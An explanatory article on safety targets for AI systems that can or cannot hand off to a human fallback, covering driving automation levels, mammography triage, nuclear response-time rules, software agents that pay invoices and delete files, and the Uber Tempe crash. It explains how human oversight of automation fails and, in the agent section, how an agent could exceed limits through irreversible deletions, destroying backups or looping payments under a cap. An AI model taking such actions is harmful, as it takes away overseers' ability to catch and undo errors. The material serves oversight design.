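# Human fallback or safer than human: setting safety targets for AI systems that can hand off to people and for those that cannot

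## Two designs and what each one's safety depends on

A safety target for an AI system is the highest rate of harm that a maker, buyer or regulator will accept from it. How good the software itself has to be depends on whether people can take over from it. Some systems work with people who take the cases the software cannot handle. Others act where nobody can step in before the damage is done, so the software has to meet the target alone.

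Breast cancer screening is an example where people are available to take over. Radiologists read X-rays of very many women, nearly all of them healthy, and software can do part of this reading. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated one such arrangement on past examinations, in which the software sorts examinations using two confidence thresholds. It clears the examinations it is confident are normal. It sends suspicious images, and those it is not confident about either way, to a radiologist, who does not see its verdict. A doubtful image can wait for a radiologist without harm to the patient.

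If a driverless taxi misjudges the speed of an oncoming van and turns across its path at a junction, only a second or two remain to prevent a collision. The passenger has no pedals, and a staff member watching by video would not grasp the problem until after the crash. Remote staff do help such vehicles, but with other kinds of problems. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car had already stopped by itself, so the advice only got the trip moving again.

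The two designs differ in whether a person is expected to catch the machine's error before it does harm. In a partnership, the designers count on a person, the human fallback, to do this, and a handoff is when the
 machine passes the decision or control to that person. In an unsupervised system, no person can catch the error in time. Which design a system has depends on the whole arrangement, not just the software. For example, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that driverless taxis often begin testing with a human supervisor at the wheel. When the supervisor gets out, the partnership becomes an unsupervised system, even if the software stays the same.

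Catching an error requires both noticing it and being able to act on it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, holds that the two are inseparable, and distinguishes two settings for intervention. One is continuous control in real time. A driver parking a car by hand checks and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a person who takes over from an automatic parking system has to match that pace. The other is a single decision about a single case, such as a warehouse system's order for new stock, which a manager can review and change before anyone sends it. People can serve as fallback in both settings, but the time budget differs. The time budget is the time between the request for help (or the first visible sign of trouble) and the moment when it is too late to act.

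### Who is the fallback at each driving level

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for this. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here because they differ in who catches the error.

A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver watches the road, responds to whatever the feature misses and takes over immediately when necessary. The human fallback is therefore always on duty and is responsible for every kind of error, including those the feature gives no warning of.

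At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. When something fails, or the car is about to leave that domain, the person in the driver's seat has to perform what the standard calls the fallback. They either take over the driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The system issues a request and keeps driving for "at least several seconds", which may not be long enough for a person who has been reading. Some Level 3 systems can stop safely by themselves when, for example, there is a clear hard shoulder beside them, but they cannot guarantee it everywhere in their operating domain.

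The standard requires the Level 3 user to be receptive, but not to watch the road. SAE International explains the difference by comparison with a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having monitored it. The user must react to a request to take over, or to an obvious malfunction such as a burst tyre. If a radar sensor breaks and the system detects the fault, it sends a request and the person takes over. But if the radar works and the software mistakes a stationary lorry for a bridge, the system detects nothing wrong and sends no request, and nobody in the car has the job of looking. Because of such silent failures, a Level 3 car can rely on its user when it detects a fault, but otherwise comes close to being an unsupervised system.

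At Level 4 the system performs the fallback too. It must be able to reach a safe stop without anyone's help, and its designers may prevent the occupants from taking over to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International's (2026) September revision of the standard describes Level 4 as automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". However, a safe stop, like a request for help, depends on the system detecting the problem. A taxi that detects a dead camera can pull over, but misjudging the gap at a junction would not trigger a stop because the system has not detected an error.

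A driving automation level describes the role that the driver and the system should each play. In the standard's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The 2026 revision adds a statement that the document is not a safety standard. A Level 2 car with an inattentive driver is therefore still classified as supervised, even though it is running without the supervision it was designed to need. Determining whether a car is actually supervised requires measuring how often the driver catches the system's errors.

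### The harm rate

The whole arrangement fits in one line:

Harm rate = F(1 − r) + N

F is the rate of dangerous machine failures, measured per mile driven, per scan read or per another unit that suits the task. A failure is dangerous if it would cause harm were the human fallback to do nothing, so F excludes failures that would be harmless anyway, such as when another driver brakes in time. The rescue probability, r, is the share of dangerous failures that the human fallback notices and corrects in time, so F(1 − r) is the rate of those that the person fails to correct in time. N is the harm that the handoffs themselves cause.

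Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, break down the probability of harm in much the same way. They say it depends on how often the sources of a hazard appear, how long the system operates in situations where harm is possible, and the probability that someone or something controls the hazardous event. F combines the first two, and r is the third, restricted to control by a person. Their definition of risk also includes the severity of the harm, which the formula above leaves out. The formula counts a scraped bumper the same as a death, so distinguishing them requires a separate calculation for each class of harm, with its own F, r and N.

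N is easy to forget because a handoff looks like a pure safety measure. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes one way a handoff can cause harm. When a person and a machine take turns at the controls, the person can lose track of the machine's mode and do something that would be right in another mode. For example, a driver lets the car drift, believing that lane-keeping is on when it has just switched off. Investigators have implicated such mode errors in aviation accidents and in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. N also includes needless rescues, such as when a driver grabs the wheel from a car that was coping or a doctor overrules a correct reading.

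An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose that N is zero, human drivers crash twice per million miles, and a machine makes 20 dangerous errors per million miles. On its own, the machine is ten times worse than the human drivers. If a person beside it rescues nine failures out of ten (r = 0.9), 20 × 0.1 = 2 crashes per million miles remain, which matches the human rate. Without that person, r is 0, and the machine must make only two dangerous errors per million miles to match human drivers, a tenth as many as before.

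| Rescue probability (r) | Crashes per million miles, if the machine fails once in 50,000 miles | Miles between machine failures needed to match the human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 250,000 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 25,000 |

The harm is proportional to 1 − r, the share of failures that the person misses, so a partnership is sensitive to small drops in r. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the crashes. Silent failures also limit r. If two of the 20 failures are silent and the design relies on requests for help, a driver who answers every request perfectly still achieves only 0.9, and one slow response makes the car less safe than the human drivers. Harm from handoffs, N, raises the r required. If N is one crash per million miles, r has to rise to 0.95 for the car to match the human drivers.

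A designer also can't assume that r will stay the same when F improves, because people tend to get worse at taking over from a machine that rarely fails.

### Where the target sits

For a partnership, the safety target should therefore cover the whole of F(1 − r) + N. Tests of the software alone measure only F, which is a poor guide to whether the partnership is acceptable. The machine in the example was ten times worse than a human driver and still part of an acceptable arrangement, while a much better machine with a dozing supervisor might not be. The designer can work on the software, the person's chance of a rescue and the handoff.

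An unsupervised system has no rescues and no handoffs, so r and N are both zero, the formula reduces to F, and the target applies to F alone. The standard for F must be chosen separately, because the law may require more than matching the average driver. Nolte and colleagues report that the United Nations regulation on Level 3 cars treats a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

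The unsupervised design's road record is easier to interpret. Teoh and colleagues compared crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in the same areas and years, between 2021 and 2024. They read the companies' incident reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Nobody was at the wheel to intervene, so that rate is close to a measurement of F, although it includes crashes that other road users caused, as do the human figures. The rate for cars with supervisors on board would have depended on both F and r, so a low rate could have come from good software or alert supervisors. The result applies only within the cars' operating domain, which did not include freeways in those years. The researchers left freeways out of the human figures too.

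### One product, both designs

The screening software at the start of this section works in partnership with a radiologist only on the images it refers. Like any system that passes on the hard cases, it decides the rest alone. No radiologist looks at the examinations it settles as normal, so r is zero for them. If one of them contains a tumour, the woman may learn of it only from symptoms or at her next screening, when the harm, a delayed diagnosis, has already happened.

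The share of examinations that software clears without a radiologist can be large. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* examined a hypothetical triage of 99,489 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. The software scored each examination from 1 upwards. If it alone had cleared every examination with a score of 5 or less, radiologists would have had 55.4% fewer to read, and the cleared group would have included 15 of the 688 cancers, or about one in every 3,700 examinations. With a cut-off of 7, the reduction grows to 70.8% and the number of cancers cleared to 21. The extra 15,297 examinations contain six cancers, or one in about 2,550, so they are riskier than those cleared at the lower cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces the radiologists' workload, but it also moves thousands of women from a system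 that includes radiologists to one that relies on software alone, where a different safety target applies. Both 15 and 21 are low estimates of what the software would miss, because they include only cancers that the radiologists had caught.

Other ways of using such software keep a person on every image. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial summarised in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the software's risk score decided whether one radiologist or two would read an examination. Screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women than the usual routine, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. This result supports using the software alongside radiologists, but it does not carry over to a scheme in which nobody reads some of the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the past decade's studies,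 supports the software as a second reader and a way to save work, but finds that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to justify replacing the radiologist.

Software agents that ask for approval before some actions but not others have the same mixed structure, and so do cars. SAE International assigns its levels to features, and one car can have features at different levels. A driver might use a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam and a Level 4 feature on the open motorway, perhaps within the same half hour. The driver would be the human fallback in the first case and a passenger in the second, and a driver who confuses the two roles adds to N.

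## Testing whether a person can step in in time

Anyone who designs a partnership relies on some value of r, the rescue probability. Measuring r takes a lot of work, but some failures leave too little time for any person to rescue them, so a simpler check first compares the time each failure leaves with the time people need. The check ends in a decision about credit, which is how much rescuing the designer may attribute to the person when calculating the harm rate.

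1. List the dangerous failures, separately and concretely. For a motorway car the list might include a broken radar, lane markings that vanish at roadworks, and a stationary lorry that the software takes for a bridge.
2. For each failure, decide whether the system would notice it. If it would, the clock starts at the request for help. If not, the clock starts at the first sign a person could see, and only if somebody has the job of looking.
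3. Estimate the time budget under the worst conditions in the operating domain, such as top speed and poor visibility.
4. Compare the budget with the slow end of human response times, including the time to carry out the action as well as to start it.
5. Check whether the system can reach a safe stop by itself, or whether someone can undo the damage afterwards.
6. Give the person full, partial or no credit for that failure.

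A failure gets full credit if even slow responders can finish in time. The designer can then use a high r for that failure, though the value should still come from tests with real people. Partial credit suits a failure that only some people would catch, or that people could catch only at lower speeds. With no credit, r is zero and the software has to meet the target alone, even though the person may still prevent some of those accidents.

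The required r determines how slow a responder the design must allow for. If r has to be 0.95, at least 95 people in 100 must finish within the budget, so the time to check against the budget is the 95th fastest.

Whether the system notices the failure can matter more than anything else in the list. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises an experiment with 72 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and reached 52% in some conditions without one. Assuming every scenario would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing, r was 0.94 with the warning and as low as 0.48 without it.

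### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action on the controls. Many researchers count an action as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

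Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers were given, rather than how fast they could move. The longest mean appears to come from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody needed to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. A designer therefore has to test people with a seven-second budget to learn what they can do in seven seconds.

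Holding a phone or tablet also added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. A car owner who has not been asked to take over for months is more like a participant on the first trial.

Zhang and colleagues note that these averages are also too low because the studies dropped participants who never responded. They add that the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, determine the risk of a collision, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their data.

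Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including that meta-analysis, and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed. Most drivers cluster around the shorter times, and a long tail of drivers takes much longer. A log-normal curve has this shape, and it gives the probability that someone has still not responded after time T:

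P(no response by T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

T½ is the median response time, σ measures the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a similar method that nuclear analysts use to estimate the chance that a control room crew fails to respond.

In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to first touch the controls, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times were log-normal, the median was about 4.0 seconds and σ about 0.41. A time budget equal to the mean would then be too short for about four drivers in ten. One in 12 would take longer than seven seconds, and one in 100 longer than 10.3 seconds. The situation was not urgent, so the same drivers might be quicker in an emergency.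 But these times don't include anything a driver has to do after first touching the controls.

At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres every second.

| Time | What takes that long | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average takeover in manufacturers' reports on real cars | 41 m |
| 2.72 s | Average of the means in the 129 studies | 98 m |
| 7 s | A common time budget in experiments | 253 m |
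| 10.3 s | Estimate exceeded by one in 100 of the older drivers who had been reading | 372 m |
| 19.79 s | Longest mean in the 129 studies | 715 m |

After taking over, the driver needs another 80 metres or so to stop, braking hard on a dry road at 8 metres per second squared. If a lorry is blocking the lane, an average driver therefore needs the request about 180 metres before reaching it, and the slow reader needs it at about 450. The car can only send the request once its sensors have detected the lorry and its software has recognised it, so sensor range limits how much time the driver can be given.

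The average of 1.14 seconds comes from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the gap between this figure and the 2.72 seconds as a sign that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator fidelity, but only five of their 129 studies used a real car, and they grouped those five with moving-base simulators. Neither comparison isolates the effect of driving on a real road, because the drivers, their activities and the situations may all have differed. Designing for 1.14 seconds would be unwise unless the drivers in the reported takeovers were as distracted as customers will be.

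### How much time to give them

Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite findings that drivers given so little time have a poor grasp of the traffic around them, and that it may not be enough for most drivers on real roads. The studies they tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each situation by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In ten of the tabulated studies, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of 6.00 seconds. The total is 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 312 metres. The buffer is large because it has to cover drivers who respond slowly, as well as the steering or braking that follows the takeover.

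If drivers have too little time to take control, they overreact, and some crash. A quick takeover can therefore be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A needlessly long budget can also make outcomes worse. Liang and colleagues propose a curve in which results improve as the budget grows past the takeover time and then decline, but they give no measured values for it. Most of the decline is in comfort and efficiency, though there is also a safety risk, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences also vary, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. On this evidence, a designer who is unsure should choose the longer budget, as long as the driver can see why the request came.

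### How older industries settled the question by rule

Nuclear regulators faced the same choice between people and automatic systems decades ago, and settled much of it with a fixed time limit. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the 30-minute rule, under which safety systems should start automatically and run without human help when a fault would need a response in less than about 30 minutes. The guide cites International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the plant.

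For slower faults, the plant's owner may count on the crew if they have enough time to act. That time is measured from when control room instruments show that a safety system is needed. The owner cautiously estimates how long the crew takes to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The owner must assume that the crew starts to act only after that time or after 30 minutes, whichever is later. The crew must then finish before it is too late for the safety system to bring the plant to a safe state.

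Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a leak and 10 minutes to open the right valves, and that the valves must be open within 35 minutes. The crew would probably finish in 22 minutes. Under the rule, though, the valves count as opening at minute 40 at the earliest, so the operators get no credit. The owner could automate the valves or extend the deadline by installing a bigger tank of cooling water.

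The 30-minute figure is a design principle and, as ONR states, not a measurement of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Under the guide, designers should also prevent operators from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly, while still letting them start one early.

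The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, is a more detailed version. It sets time tests for deciding whether an operator may perform an action or a machine must. According to an industry draft on which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented (NRC, 2008), analysts add the time until the first indication, the time for diagnosis, and at least one minute for each separate manipulation of the controls. The total must be less than the time available. The draft argued that operators who see two separate alarms need hardly any time for diagnosis, but the regulator's reviewers objected that the failure in question would set off a cascade of alarms, which would slow diagnosis.

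The regulator had already seen owners rely too readily on their operators. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey. After a small coolant leak, operators there had to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The regulator had approved an arrangement that involved more than ten manual actions. The owner then changed the procedure, leaving 11.3 minutes for the whole job. If the new procedure needed as many actions and each took a minute, they would have taken at least 11 minutes, leaving the crew less than 20 seconds to notice the problem and make up for any mistake. The regulator found that the owner had not justified the change. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close by itself, so no crew had shown that it could cope in the time. The owner's analysis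 had also left out plausible operator errors.

The evidence behind such time limits is thin. According to NRC, the regulator's own advisers opposed relying on the 1994 edition of the standard in 1995 because they could not review its technical basis. NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the regulator considered requiring a time criterion for operators' actions, then closed the matter in 2000 without any new requirement. For an early cost estimate, its staff had assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands during the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. Though only assumptions, these rates show why engineers prefer automation for fast faults. The American Nuclear Society still maintains the standard, now titled *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

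Human reliability analysts use a time-reliability curve, which shows how the probability that a crew has not yet responded correctly falls over time. Unlike a fixed limit, the curve does not treat 29 minutes and 31 minutes as completely different. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) helped to establish this kind of analysis. Chemical plants commonly use a coarser method, layer of protection analysis. Its users generally assume that an operator's response to an alarm prevents at most nine accidents in ten (r ≤ 0.9 in the harm-rate formula), and they allow even that only if the operator has enough time and the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed.

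The 30-minute limit is not useful for cars, but the burden of proof still applies. A person who has less time than the limit gets no credit unless the owner can show why an exception is safe. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road is also engaged, but many faults are possible, some are hard to see, and stopping in a motorway lane may be the wrong response. A Level 3 user who is reading is not even engaged.

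### A car, a scan and an airliner

Suppose the machine from the earlier example is a Level 3 motorway car. It has 20 dangerous failures per million miles, compared with two crashes for human drivers. In eight of these failures (the breakdown is also invented), the car detects in advance that it is reaching a limit, such as the end of the approved road, and gives 30 seconds' notice. In seven, it detects a problem only five seconds before a collision. In the other five, it gives no warning.

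The first eight get full credit, and r for them might be 0.95 in tests. The next seven get partial credit, say 0.5, because five seconds is enough for some drivers but not for slow ones. The silent failures get none, because the user has no duty to watch the road. The driver therefore prevents a crash in 7.6 + 3.5 = 11.1 of the 20 failures, so r is about 0.56 and 8.9 crashes remain. If the car could reach a safe stop after every failure it detects, the first 15 would no longer need a driver, but the five silent failures would still cause two and a half times as many crashes as human drivers have. More notice and better safe stops cannot prevent those crashes, so the designer has to improve the software's perception or give somebody the job of watching.

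When breast screening software refers a scan to a radiologist, the radiologist has hours or days to do a reading that takes minutes, which earns full credit on time. There is just as much time to check a scan that the software clears alone before the result goes out, but nobody does. The clinic could ask radiologists to re-read a random 5% of the cleared scans before it sends the letters. That would be a good way to estimate how many cancers the software misses, but it could not raise r for cleared scans above 0.05.

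An airliner in cruise cannot stop, but if it loses all its engines at 11,000 metres, it can glide for roughly 20 minutes, with two trained pilots on duty to respond. On time alone, the pilots earn full credit for many failures. But pilots can have enough time to act and still not work out what is wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The crew had a little over four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, which is far longer than any driver gets and much longer than it takes to recover from a stall, but they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. Nuclear analysts count diagnosis separately from action for this reason. For failures that are hard to understand, pilots should get only partial credit until crews have shown in a simulator that they can diagnose them.

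### A software agent that spends money or deletes files

A software agent carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as paying a company's invoices and tidying its files, and each action takes a fraction of a second. If the agent has permission to pay a supplier without asking, the money may be gone before anyone could read the payment request, so a person watching the screen does not count as a fallback.

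Unlike a car at 130 km/h, an agent can usually wait. The designer can hold every payment until a member of staff approves it, or until the next afternoon so that someone can cancel it. The designer therefore chooses how much time people have to step in. Waiting slows the agent down, and an agent that asks about everything saves little work, so the designer has to decide which actions are worth holding.

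The best dividing line is whether someone can reverse the action. Moving a file to a recycle bin that keeps it for 30 days is reversible, and the 30 days are the time budget. Deleting the file permanently, sending an email or transferring money to a stranger's account is usually irreversible, so a person has to step in beforehand. Some actions are only reversible on paper:

- Nobody may notice in time. If the agent discards a contract that no one opens until the annual audit, the 30 days will have passed.
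- The consequences may spread. Restoring a deleted price list does not recall the quotations that went out without it.
- The agent may be able to destroy the means of recovery. If its permissions include emptying the bin or deleting the backups, every deletion is potentially irreversible.

An error can spread further when it comes early in a long task. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent that does not recognise its mistake will not ask for help, and may take dozens of further actions that depend on it. Whoever undoes the mistake then needs a log of everything that followed and a way to restore the whole system to an earlier point.

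The number of actions also limits r. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer has six hours to check them, at one minute each. The reviewer can check 360, or 18%. If errors are spread evenly and the reviewer can't tell where they are, r cannot exceed 0.18, even if the reviewer catches every error in the actions they check. But if 1,900 of the actions only read data or are truly reversible, the reviewer can check all of the remaining 100 in 100 minutes.

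With ten such agents, the irreversible actions come to 1,000 a day, and the same reviewer can check only 36% of them. The company could hire two more reviewers, although people who approve hundreds of nearly identical requests tend to stop reading them. It could also make more actions reversible, for example by removing the agents' permission to delete anything permanently. A spending limit caps the harm from payments that nobody checks. The limit has to apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, because an agent stuck in a loop can make 200 payments of £49 without breaking a £50 limit. Nobody checks payments below the limit, so the agent's own error rate has to be low enough for the money at stake.

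## Measuring how well people rescue a machine that rarely fails

People may fail to step in even when they have enough time. A reviewer with a minute for each payment may approve an invoice without reading it, and a driver with ten seconds to take over may be looking at a phone. People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors when the machine rarely makes any, so a rescue probability, r, that a maker measured on last year's software may be too high for a newer version that fails less often.

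The earlier machine makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 miles, so with r at 0.9 it crashes once in 500,000 miles. Suppose engineers cut its dangerous errors to one in 200,000 miles. If r stayed at 0.9, it would crash once in 2 million miles. But if drivers relax and r drops to 0.5, it crashes once in 400,000 miles, which is more often than before the improvement. These numbers are only illustrative. The improvement reduces crashes as long as r stays above 0.6. At 0.6, drivers miss 40% of the errors instead of 10%, which cancels out the fourfold drop in errors.

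A tenfold improvement in the software would avoid this effect, because the car would then be as safe with its driver asleep as the original car and driver were together. The danger comes from smaller improvements, which can lead people to stop watching before the software is good enough to do without them.

A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with the original system on would experience a dangerous failure about once every four years. With the improved system, it would be about once every 17 years, so many owners would sell the car without ever experiencing one.

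### Why people miss failures

The simplest reason is that people can't watch for long when very little happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators in automated industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention under these conditions for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

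Complacency is a different problem, in which a person could pay attention but checks less because the machine has always been right. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which people braked later after using automation that had worked every time than after using automation that had worked half the time. Drivers using the reliable automation may have assumed that the car would deal with the hazard. Rest breaks might help a tired monitor but would not make a complacent one more suspicious.

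Automation bias affects people who read the machine's advice rather than watch it work. They follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or do nothing because the machine has not prompted them to act. In a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system that de Winter and colleagues describe, the operators who followed wrong advice most often were less likely to check the raw sensor data. This is a reason to hide the software's assessment from a radiologist until after the reading, as in the screening arrangement described at the start.

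A person can also notice a failure and still not know what to do, because they have lost track of the situation. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls the wider problem the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over.

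Not all drivers lose situation awareness when automation is on. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (de Winter et al., 2014) found that situation awareness deteriorated when drivers did other things, but improved in some experiments because motivated drivers used their spare attention to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings in more recent studies of partial automation, both on drivers' workload and on how much they look away from the road. Drivers' motivation and what else there is to do in the car may explain some of these differences.

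Finally, people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when something is wrong and the plant is hardest to control. She also worried that early automated plants relied on skills people had learned by running them by hand, which later generations would not have.

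The evidence for skill loss is weaker than the evidence for the other problems. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments on automation and skill, and the evidence they did find was correlational. For example, short-haul pilots flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. In an older laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level did worse when they returned to the task after one or two years, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. That delay might be acceptable in a slow chemical process, but a driver doesn't have 15 minutes to practice in an emergency.

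### How fast the rescue probability falls

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from 18 experiments, mostly with students doing simulated control tasks, that compared smaller and larger degrees of automation. The pooled results use Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if always with worse, and 0 if the two are unrelated. While the automation worked, tau was +0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, tau was −0.34, based on nine of the experiments. Tau between degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.29.

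The trade-off was steeper where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure is uncertain because there were so few experiments. People who still choose the action themselves seem to stay better prepared to take over.

A designer can't tell from these figures whether r would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 or to 0.5. A rank correlation shows the direction and consistency of an effect, but not how many failures people miss. The experiments also varied how much of the task the machine did, rather than how often it failed. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. The evidence gives good reason to expect r to fall, but the drop to 0.5 in the example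 remains a guess until somebody measures r on the system in question.

Measuring r, the share of failures that people catch, requires counting the failures they miss as well. Suppose a maker gives 50 drivers one surprise failure each on a test track, and 45 of them catch it. The estimate of r is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. For a machine with 20 dangerous failures per million miles, that interval corresponds to between 0.7 and 4.4 crashes per million miles. Each driver can be surprised only once, because they will be watching for the next failure. The drivers should also have used the system for months beforehand, since an hour of practice won't make them as complacent as an owner.

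Road data avoid the artificial setting but take longer to collect. If cars fail dangerously once every 200,000 miles, a fleet has to drive about 10 million miles to produce 50 dangerous failures. The maker also has to replay each intervention in a simulator to find out whether the car would have crashed without it. Otherwise, needless interventions would count as rescues, and r would look too high.

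### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

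| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times | Kept looking down |
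| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside its path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Was still holding back | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
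| 0.02 | Was travelling at 39 mph | Turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The failure was silent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car gave no alert for another second after that. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the design relied on the operator to recognise the danger.

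The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. That was probably enough, though two seconds is short even for someone who is watching. The actual operator had about one second after looking up.

The driver had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A test based on alerts like that one would have given her a good score but revealed little about whether she would catch a failure that came with no alert.

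The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It seldom reviewed the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, yet it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. This was a warning that r might be lower than the value assumed in the design.

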